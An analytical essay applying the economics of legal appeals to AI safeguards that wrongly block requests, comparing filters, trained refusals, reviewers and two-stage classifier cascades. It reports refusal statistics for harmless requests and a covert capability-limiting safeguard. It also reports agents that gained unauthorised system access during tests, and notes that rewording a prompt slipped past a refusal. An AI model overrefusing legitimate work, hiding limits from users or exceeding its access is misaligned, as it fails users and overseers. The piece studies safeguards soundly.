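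Shavell's argument requires that people appeal when they lost because of an error and not when they lost rightly. His *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process"* (1996) explains when this happens. Someone who lost because of an error is more likely to win a reversal than someone who lost rightly, and so has a higher expected return from appealing. If the cost of appealing lies between the two returns, only the first person appeals. If the cost is so low that both would appeal, a fee can deter the second, and if it is so high that neither would, a subsidy can lead the first to appeal.

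The reply answers Schwartz (1995), who argued in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process"* that the sorting would break down. If only wronged litigants appealed, a rational judge would notice and reverse every appealed decision, which would give everyone a reason to appeal. Shavell's solution is a procedural rule forbidding judges to treat the fact of an appeal as evidence of error. Schwartz considers this unrealistic, because a judge who has the information will want to use it. An AI company can probably enforce such a rule more easily, at least when the reviewer is a model that sees only the request and the supporting evidence.

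In practice, people with weak cases also appeal. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States failed, and says that litigants bring too many partly because they do not pay the court's costs or their opponents'. Shavell suggests letting them ask for a cheap preliminary review. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary review reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. On those figures, a case should end if its initial chance of reversal is below about 23%, go to preliminary review if it is between 23% and 69%, and go straight to a full appeal if it is higher. An AI service could similarly have a model review complaints before a person does. That would lower *k* and shorten the queue, but it would improve *a*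 only if it also made complaining easier or more rewarding.

Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of review leads adjudicators to make better initial decisions. A classifier does not respond to that threat, so an AI service gets this benefit only if its staff use reversals to retrain the classifier or move its threshold. Even then, the data from appeals are skewed, because people appeal wrongful blocks but not harmful requests that the classifier allowed.

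### How AI users differ from litigants

Unlike a losing litigant, who knows that the court has ruled, an AI user may not know that a safeguard has acted. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard deliberately weakened the model's help with advanced AI development without telling the user. As Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. While the safeguard stayed hidden, a researcher who received a poor answer did not know there was a decision to appeal against, so *a* was practically zero.

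Users who can see that they were blocked have the knowledge that Shavell's argument requires, at least about themselves. The graduate student knows that she works in a laboratory and means no harm, but she may not know whether the block was an error under the company's rules. If her question falls within a deliberate safety margin, the reviewer will uphold the block, and *c* will be low no matter how good her evidence is.

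She also has much less at stake than a litigant. Suppose an answer would save her 20 minutes, she has a 60% chance of winning an appeal, and the answer will have lost half its value by the time she hears back. The appeal is then worth six minutes to her, so she will not fill in a ten-minute form, though she might press a button and write one sentence. Making appeals this easy is equivalent to Shavell's subsidy.

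But the subsidy sorts people as Shavell describes only if those blocked by mistake expect to gain more from an appeal than those blocked correctly. For AI misuse the reverse may be true, because an attacker may have enough at stake to outweigh his lower chance of success. If he values the answer as much as a 40-hour week of work, an appeal is worth an hour to him even with a 5% chance of release and the same loss from delay. Any fee high enough or form long enough to deter him would deter the student first.

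Scrutiny may restore the sorting. An appeal that asks for an employer's name or shows a conversation to a human reviewer is a small burden for an honest virologist but a large one for an attacker. Schwartz objected that courts cannot charge unjustified appellants more because courts cannot identify them. Scrutiny avoids this problem because most of the burden falls on people with something to hide, without anyone having to identify them first. However, it also deters honest users who value their privacy, which lowers *a* again.

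Some users who do not appeal will learn which topics get blocked and stop asking about them. Schwartz criticised Shavell for treating the cases that reach trial courts as fixed, and a similar problem arises here because questions that users have learned not to ask appear in neither the count of wrongful blocks nor the appeal rate.

### How much worse a miss is

All the figures so far assume that a miss is far worse than a wrongful block. This is plausible for help with weapons of mass destruction, but *M* is the harm of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that one harmful answer decides whether it happens. If a catastrophe is a billion times as bad as a wrongful block and that chance is one in a million, *M* is 1,000. If the chance is one in 10,000, *M* is 100,000 and the threshold without review falls to 0.001%. Nobody can estimate these chances well, so the threshold is equally uncertain.

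*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might at least structure the estimate. The developer first estimates how much large-scale harm novices would cause without the AI assistant, given how long an attempt takes and how much time they are willing to spend, and then how much they would cause if the assistant had no safeguards. Testers then try to get harmful requests past the safeguards and record how long this takes, and the developer uses their times to estimate how many attackers would give up. The final figure is the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk without the assistant. In this model, a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping every harmful request, because attackers have limited patience.

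Ordinary fraud is different because a missed request may polish a message that the scammers would have sent anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and error-free. It also reports that malicious users increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. If *M* is 10 times *W*, the threshold is about 9%, both without review and with the appeals in the table. A filter that stopped every payment reminder with a 1% chance of being part of a scam would therefore do more harm than good. An automatic second check would lower the threshold to about 0.7%, so it would be reasonable to flag that reminder for the check, but not to refuse it beforehand.

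For some medical questions, a refusal can do as much harm as a bad answer. Someone who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together may take them while waiting for help. If the two harms are equal, the operator should block only requests that are more likely to be harmful than not. Appeals don't help here, because a correction the next day undoes none of the harm from the refusal (*d* = 1).

Outright refusals of medical questions seem to be rare, at least on tests. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages and found overall refusal rates between zero and 0.44%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had the highest rate. It refused no questions in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Those are only six and eight refusals, but they suggest that refusals may most hurt users who have fewer other sources in their own language.

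Answering can also do harm. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested three models on questions related to eating disorders and found that none consistently refused in risky situations. Some replies opened with a warning or advice to see a specialist but then gave unsafe dietary instructions.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, asking them to rate the refusals in a set of scenarios from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7). The professionals' average was 4.07, close to neutral, and the users' was 3.64. Together, they rated the short-term effects worse than the long-term ones, at 3.49 against 4.07. The ratings varied widely, and most of the scenarios came from news reports and online complaints, which tend to describe bad experiences. The results therefore don't show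 that refusals in this area are harmful on balance, but they give no support to treating *W* as negligible. The worse short-term ratings are also consistent with the idea that much of the loss occurs before any appeal could succeed.

### Catastrophic cost and added harm

If there is no limit on *M*, the rule seems to justify blocking anything. If *M* is a billion, the operator should refuse every request with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, and no filter can be that certain that even a request for a soup recipe is harmless. This objection matters in practice because Anthropic justifies blocking widely in biology by appealing to catastrophic misuse.

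One reply is to count only the harm that an answer adds beyond what the person could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which developed the idea for models that anyone can download. As *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises it, an assessor identifies a threat, establishes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of additional risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. For an AI model that answers search queries, the comparison would be with ordinary web search.

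On this view, a textbook fact about a pathogen has an *M* near zero even if the pathogen could kill millions, because an attacker who is refused can find the fact with a quick search. *M* is higher for help troubleshooting a failed experiment, because few sources other than an expert can provide it. The reply therefore removes the absurd cases but leaves a strong argument for caution about the most advanced help. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework has no way to weigh added risk against added benefit. The threshold rule does this through *W*, but applying it requires numbers that the framework does not supply.

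Developers can also abuse the choice of comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing a new model only with other available models. If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times the original. Similarly, a company could relax a filter because a competitor already answers the question, and the competitor could then give the same reason for not tightening its own.

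Companies do not always accept the added-harm test. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available elsewhere. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model will not reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how he obtained them. The policy may still fit the test, because collecting scattered details into one account saves a would-be imitator time. But the limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking. A historian cannot win an appeal by explaining her purpose, so *c* is zero for her.

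The same test applies to wrongful blocks. If another service would answer the student's question equally well, she loses a few minutes and *W* is small, which may be why she doesn't appeal. If only the most advanced models could have found the fault in her experiment, she may lose months of work. Those models could also add most to an attacker's abilities, so *M* and *W* tend to rise together. A large *M* alone therefore doesn't determine how low the threshold should be.

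## Which layer should carry the caution

An operator can block more requests at any layer. It can lower the threshold of the input filter or the output classifier, train the model to refuse more often, or tell human reviewers to uphold doubtful blocks. The calculations so far have distinguished layers mainly by their error rates, but layers also differ in how much information they have about a request and in how easily somebody can undo their mistakes.

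### A nurse's question at four layers

A nurse asks a chatbot how much morphine would kill an adult. She has taken over a patient whose chart shows a larger dose than she expected, and she wants to know how much danger he is in. Someone planning a suicide or a murder could ask the same question.

The table compares the layers that might stop her question. The times are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

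| Layer | Information available | Time needed to retune it | Trace of a wrongful block | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt, sometimes with earlier messages and files | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for new training data | A score and a flag in a log | A second check, before the user is refused |
| Model refusal | The whole conversation and the operator's instructions | Weeks or months for new training, hours for new instructions | A reply stored like any other | Usually nobody, unless the user tries again |
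| Output classifier | The actual answer, often with the question | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for new training data | A score, a flag and the blocked answer | A second check, which can release the answer |
| Human reviewer | Stored records and whatever the user adds | Days or weeks for new guidance | A recorded decision | A more senior reviewer |

The input filter gives her question a high score because it is about a fatal dose. If the filter reads only her latest message, it misses what she wrote earlier about the chart. If it reads the whole conversation, it has that context, but anyone could have invented the patient. The filter flags her question if the threshold is deliberately low. A second check can clear the question within seconds under escalation, and the flag stays in the log. If the operator later finds many such questions among the cleared flags, it can raise the threshold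 the same day.

Suppose the question reaches the model, which has just helped her interpret the patient's kidney results. Without stating a lethal dose, the model can ask what has happened, or explain which signs of overdose to look for and tell her to call the doctor on duty. If it refuses instead, the output classifier lets the refusal through, because the later automatic layers check for harmful answers and don't detect when a needed answer is missing.

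If the model does answer, the output classifier scores the text she would receive. Advice about monitoring and antidotes reads very differently from instructions for an undetected killing, even when the questions are identical. A wrongful block at this layer wastes more of her time, since the model has already written the answer, but it is also the easiest to reverse because a second check only has to release the finished text.

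Human reviewers can find out the most about a blocked user, for instance by asking for proof that she works at a hospital. But if a reviewer doesn't open her complaint until the next morning, she will already have phoned a pharmacist or managed without the answer. Telling reviewers to be cautious would also defeat their purpose, which is to release harmless requests that earlier layers stopped.

### Why the model is a bad place for a safety margin

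Overblocking adds a safety margin of mostly harmless requests to the harmful ones a safeguard blocks. Training a model to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions is therefore not overblocking. Blocking the requests in the margin makes sense only if the operator can adjust the margin, find the wrongful blocks and reverse them. All three are harder when the caution is trained into the model's weights.

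An operator can't adjust a model's tendency to refuse by moving a threshold. That tendency is spread through the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of language and science, so training it to refuse more in virology may also change its answers on other subjects. Refusals can also depend more on a prompt's wording than on its danger. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge.

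Correcting a trained habit is slow. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company responded when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to please). It first reverted to an earlier version and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before each conversation. For GPT-5 it used further training, because system prompts are easy to change but have a more limited effect. An operator whose model refuses too much has the same options.

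A new system prompt can still have a large effect on refusals, but the operator can't easily predict it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on biology questions and tried four alternative wordings of the system prompt on a subset of models and questions. Refusal rates for the three non-Anthropic models in that subset varied by 27 to 87 percentage points depending on the wording. An operator trying to let through a few more harmless requests could therefore let through many harmful ones.

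Wrongful refusals by the model are also hard to find afterwards. A classifier's block creates a log entry that the operator can count and sample, while a refusal is stored as an ordinary reply. The operator can use another model to find refusals in its logs fairly well. Three AI judges labelled most responses in RefusalBench, and all three chose different labels for only 2% of them, nearly always because they disagreed about the type of refusal. But a person or another model still has to decide which of the refused requests were harmless, usually after the users have left.

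When a model wrongly refuses a request, even a reviewer who spots the mistake at once has no answer to release. The operator would have to send the request to a different model, or to the same model with different instructions. If the operator did this for every refusal, refusals would become a kind of flag. Otherwise, almost no wrongful refusals reach review, so review gives the operator no reason to make the model more cautious than it would be as the only safeguard.

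The comparison is different for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs a copy can leave out the developer's filters and need not send complaints to the developer. Trained refusals may then be the only safeguard that comes with the model, but the developer cannot correct the model's overcaution in copies already downloaded.

### Answering in part

However, the model can decide how much to say, whereas a filter can only pass or flag a request. This matters most for dual-use questions, where a general explanation is often harmless but a detailed procedure is not. Explaining how to recognise an overdose without stating a lethal dose gives the nurse most of what she needs and gives little to someone with worse aims.

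OpenAI adopted a training method based on this idea, called safe-completions, for GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Under the older policy on wrongdoing, the model refused requests that resembled a search for "advice or instructions". Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods when asked how car thieves work, but it should refuse to give even general information if the user states a harmful aim.

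As Yuan and colleagues explain, the training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason through the written policy and then choose a full answer, a restricted answer or a refusal with alternatives. In the second, it writes answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and more serious policy violations lower the safety score further. The reward is the product of the two, as some invented scores for a dual-use chemistry question illustrate. A full procedure might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Adding a risky detail to that explanation might raise helpfulness to 0.8 but cut safety to 0.5, which would lower the reward to 0.4. Training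 therefore favours the most useful answer that stays within the policy, which is rarely a bare refusal.

On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data. It also offered a model of the circuit without numbers.

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These models differ in much besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained and compared a matched pair in which only the safety method differed. They collected four answers from every model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had an AI model grade them. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the matched pair, the new method made answers to dual-use prompts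 safer and left safety on other prompts about the same, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

The new model's mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, the new method was as safe as refusal training on these prompts and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

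Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |

The human ratings are more convincing evidence than the AI grader's scores, because the grader's helpfulness scale favours the new method on malicious prompts. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and general safety advice the next lowest. This may explain part of the matched model's gain of more than a point on those prompts. The gain was small on harmless prompts, where wrongful blocks occur.

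Partial answers also create wrongful blocks that are hard to count. A licensed pyrotechnician who needed the figures did not get them from GPT-5, but a system that counts only outright refusals would record her request as answered. The reward also doesn't account for her licence unless she mentions it and the model treats her claim as true.

Since then, researchers have tried to improve both refusals and the decision to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves a model's boundary between answering and refusing unchanged but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. The number of wrongful blocks stays the same, but each one does less harm. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead trains the model to refuse less. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a score for usefulness and a score for not refusing. The paper's scale of refusals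 runs from a full answer to a shutdown, in which the model also rejects safe requests similar to the original one.

The model can refuse plainly harmful requests and answer doubtful ones in less detail, using context that a classifier may lack. A classifier with a second check behind it is the better place to overblock deliberately, because the operator can count the extra requests it blocks and release the ones blocked by mistake.

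### How often models refuse harmless requests

Early tests of overblocking used harmless questions that sounded dangerous. XSTest had 250, written by hand, and OR-Bench later had 80,000. More recent measurements separate ordinary traffic from specialised work, and the overblocking rates for the two are very different.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of three downloadable models on ordinary traffic, using 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The prompts are all in English and come from single exchanges, with duplicates and very long texts removed. An AI judge sorted the replies.

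| Model | Refused | Changed the subject of the request | Asked for clarification | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 94.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 93.6% |

The collection leaves out prompts marked as toxic, but some harmful ones probably remain, so not every refusal was wrongful. A refusal rate of 2.3% is 23,000 per million requests, compared with the 500 per million that Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers marked for refusal. Those classifiers cover a much narrower set of dangers and ran on different traffic, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that an operator could review its classifier flags perfectly and still leave most wrongful blocks in place, because the model itself made them.

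Specialists face much higher refusal rates. RefusalBench has 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each set differ only in their target protein: the first is a harmless human protein, the second is from a dangerous pathogen, and the third is a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave each of 19 models every prompt five times. The table shows refusal rates for six of those models.

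| Model | Harmless human protein | Dual-use target | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

Two more Claude models refused about a third of the harmless tasks, and none of the other eleven models refused more than 6%. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3 behaved in opposite ways, but neither distinguished much between the targets. Grok 4.20 distinguished between them best. The dual-use tasks also describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them is not necessarily right. But the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is hard to defend on these results, because refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled while refusals of dual-use tasks were already at 100%.

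The move to safe-completions did not end high refusal rates at OpenAI either. GPT-5.5, released after GPT-5, refused 57.9% of the harmless tasks. OpenAI reported a rate of 2.2% for the later GPT-6 Astra, but it used different prompts, so the two figures do not show that refusals fell. Partial answers have become common, though. Half of the 18 most advanced models in RefusalBench mostly avoided outright refusal on dual-use tasks but often left out part of the answer.

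Refusals do more damage when a model runs a long task by itself. As Weidener and colleagues point out, an automated research process stops if the model refuses any one step. If each of ten steps had an independent 3% chance of refusal, about 26% of runs would fail to finish.

RefusalBench doesn't show which layer refused. The researchers reached the models through the companies' public services, so a refusal could come from the model or from a filter around it. For Anthropic, several results suggest filters. Nearly all of its refusals (99.8%) fell under the same policy reason, and changing the system prompt moved its models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 points. In a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts, every Anthropic refusal was marked as filtered content. If filters also caused most of the wrongful blocks, Anthropic could reduce them without retraining the model. A biologist who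 is refused may not know which layer blocked her question, so she may not know whether rewording it could help.

### Whether guardrails make a model misbehave

A more serious objection to trained-in caution is that it might change how a model treats its users. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026) makes this argument about a November 2026 incident involving a swarm of AI agents. The author's cofounder, known as Davidad, had met what the post calls a functional equivalent of the refusal alluded to in its title, when the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* refuses to let an astronaut back on board.

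Attackers try persistently and skilfully to get forbidden help from models, and developers train models to resist them to a degree that no human could match. In simeon_c's view, this resistance cannot stay confined to the forbidden requests. The model comes to treat anything near the topic as a threat, and may then act against its own user or try to gain power. The post compares this to trauma and paranoia, but its prediction that misbehaviour rises steeply as a task gets closer to a forbidden subject does not depend on models having feelings.

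Because skilled attackers get around AI safeguards anyway, simeon_c proposes removing most of the cybersecurity ones and helping companies defend themselves. For biology, simeon_c would keep the classifiers but remove the trained-in guardrails that change the model's values.

One incident can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is or what caused it. The agents might have done the same thing without misuse training, perhaps because they misunderstood their instructions or pursued their task too narrowly. Separating these causes would require running the same task on otherwise identical models with and without the guardrails. simeon_c connected the incident to guardrails only two days afterwards and presents the explanation as a hypothesis that needs experiments.

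The best reply comes from cases in which models misbehaved with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect the released versions. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these explanations requires excessive caution, and the models did too much.

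The reply also offers a simpler explanation for the cluster of cybersecurity incidents that simeon_c treats as a warning sign. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed came from tests built by the same outside partner, where models had attack tasks and an accidental route to real targets. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as severe. But the scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that only obstructed its user. Removing the released safeguards may also have left trained-in refusals in place. Overall, the incidents weaken simeon_c's explanation but don't refute it.

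Whether developers should remove the cyber safeguards built into closed models depends on how many attacks those safeguards prevent. One of the tests proposed in simeon_c's post does not measure this. The post says developers should clearly remove the safeguards if closed models enabled more than half of the recent critical cyberattacks, but that share counts only attacks that happened.

A more useful proposed experiment would have developers combine models that have stronger or weaker trained-in guardrails with filters ranging from none to very strict, and compare their behaviour as tasks move closer to cybersecurity. If stronger guardrails made behaviour worse and stricter filters did not, that would strengthen the case for putting caution in classifiers. simeon_c suspects that filters may contribute too, since a triggered filter can end an agent's run and the agent might learn to avoid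 that. In that case, besides moving the caution out of the model, the operator would have to change what happens to the agent after a flag.

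## Automatic second checks before anyone is refused

A classifier that blocks too readily does little harm if another check corrects its mistakes before the user sees a refusal. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a description of such a system. In all three, an inexpensive first stage checks every request, and a slower second stage checks only some, mostly those that look suspicious or concern a sensitive topic.

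### How Anthropic's cascade reaches a decision

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, had no second check. One classifier checked the user's prompt, another checked the model's answer, and a flag from either was enough to cause a refusal. The classifiers are named after a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, which Anthropic wrote and used to generate artificial training examples. Under these rules, according to Anthropic, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

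The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), starts with a linear probe. As a model reads and writes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to score each token (a word or part of a word). The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. The system uses a running average of the scores, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger a flag.

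If the average crosses a threshold, the system sends the conversation to an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. Anthropic trained this one from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

On the scale used for both scores, zero means an even chance that the exchange is harmful, and higher numbers mean a higher chance. Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives an exchange 1 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.8 and the answer continues. If the probe gives it 4 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.3 and the system refuses. A negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a slightly positive probe score, but not always a high one. Under a strict confirmation rule, a negative classifier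 score would always let the answer continue, so an attacker who could fool the classifier would get an answer however high the probe's score was.

Combining the scores works because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from staged attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the probe and classifier together missed fewer attacks than the two classifiers combined. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the advantage probably comes from the probe's access to different evidence.

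A flag at the first stage leads to escalation, not refusal, so Cunningham and colleagues could let that stage flag a large share of traffic and could use a cheaper, weaker model for it. Anthropic compares escalation to referring a case to a manager.

### What each change to the design achieved

The researchers measured four designs on live traffic and in staged attacks.

| Design | Traffic escalated | Traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts |
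|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | none | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | none | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | about 10% | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier combined | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The figures for the final design come from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Even if all 500 refusals per million exchanges were wrongful, the second stage would have corrected about 99% of the first stage's wrongful flags, more than the 95% assumed in the threshold calculation.

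Anthropic says refusals fell 87%, from the 0.38% it first reported for the 2025 system to 0.05%. But the researchers' own implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of queries, and from that baseline refusals fell by just under a third. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it presumably includes some correct refusals.

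The table also shows that adding a second stage barely changed the refusal rate. A single exchange classifier reading everything refused 0.038% of traffic, and the two-stage version refused 0.036%. The benefit was that Anthropic no longer had to run its best classifier on every exchange. If the second stage must confirm every refusal, a cascade can never catch more harmful requests than that stage would catch by reading everything. Overblocking at the first stage is therefore mainly a way to get similar protection for less money.

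### What the second stage costs

The saving depends on how much compute the first stage uses and how much traffic it escalates. In the two-stage version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one and escalated 10% of traffic. If one run of the larger classifier counts as 1 unit, 100 exchanges took about 33 units for the first stage and 10 for the second, so the first stage used 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, reduces the total to about 5.5 units, roughly an eighth of what it was.

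Cunningham and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction in compute of about 40 times, compares the final design with the single exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the 2025 design, the final one uses about 29 times less. Some of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering, since updating the larger classifier had already cut its compute to a third. According to Anthropic, the 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and the new one would add about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

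Because the first stage uses so little compute, the safeguard's total compute is almost proportional to the share of traffic it escalates. If Anthropic lowered the probe's threshold until it flagged 11% of traffic, the added compute would rise from about 1% to about 2%. These figures don't include the time users spend waiting.

The operator also has to decide what happens to flagged requests when the second stage fails. If it were unavailable for 0.1% of the 55,000 exchanges escalated per million, 55 would have no verdict. Refusing them all would add about a tenth to the 500 refusals, while answering them all would leave a gap that attackers could look for. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through no matter how good the classifiers were.

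### How Anthropic tested for breaches

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a single method that would make the protected model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared the answers with those of an unprotected model. A method counted as a serious breach if more than five of the answers were at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's.

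Against the final design, the testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. No method worked on all eight questions. One breach is weak evidence that the final design is the strongest of the four. At the 2025 design's breach rate, that many attempts would produce about four breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two designs, replacing half of the questions, giving testers sample questions with grading guides, and raising the rewards for methods that worked on many questions.

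The paid tests missed some weaknesses too. Expert testers outside the programme found methods that beat the two-stage version across the questions, although doing so took considerable effort and automated tools.

### Google's two thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade that uses only the prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Detection is difficult because harmful requests closely resemble defensive security work, which resembles ordinary programming.

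The first stage is again a probe, but with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdict is final. The threshold calculation led to the same three options of answering, checking and refusing, but Google's system is designed to make the fewest errors for a given amount of computing.

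To compare thresholds, the researchers weight the share of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged at 50, the share of attacks missed at 5, and the share of harmless security prompts wrongly flagged at 2. For each pair of thresholds, they calculate the weighted average error and the cost of the language model's checks. They keep the pairs that no other pair beats on both, and the operator can choose among these according to its budget.

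These weights apply to rates, not numbers of requests, so they favor convenience over safety less than they seem to. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, one percentage point of the harmless requests is about 10,000 requests, while one percentage point of the harmful ones is a single request. At that base rate, missing a harmful request counts as about 1,000 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one.

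Security professionals get much less protection from wrongful flags. The researchers consider occasional mistakes on harmless security prompts acceptable, so they give the rate of wrongful flags on those prompts a twenty-fifth of the weight they give the rate on ordinary prompts. Harmless security prompts also appeared only in the training and test data. The researchers set thresholds using the validation data, so their choice could not take these prompts into account.

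| Errors on test prompts | Selected probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security prompts wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error on all tests | 2.64% | 2.04% |

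When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The evidence for the saving is much stronger, since the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The results have helped Google deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

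Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the weighted error. Flash also wrongly flagged harmless security prompts about twice as often as the probe did. Flash's verdict replaces the probe's for uncertain prompts, so it can block a security engineer whom the probe alone would have let through.

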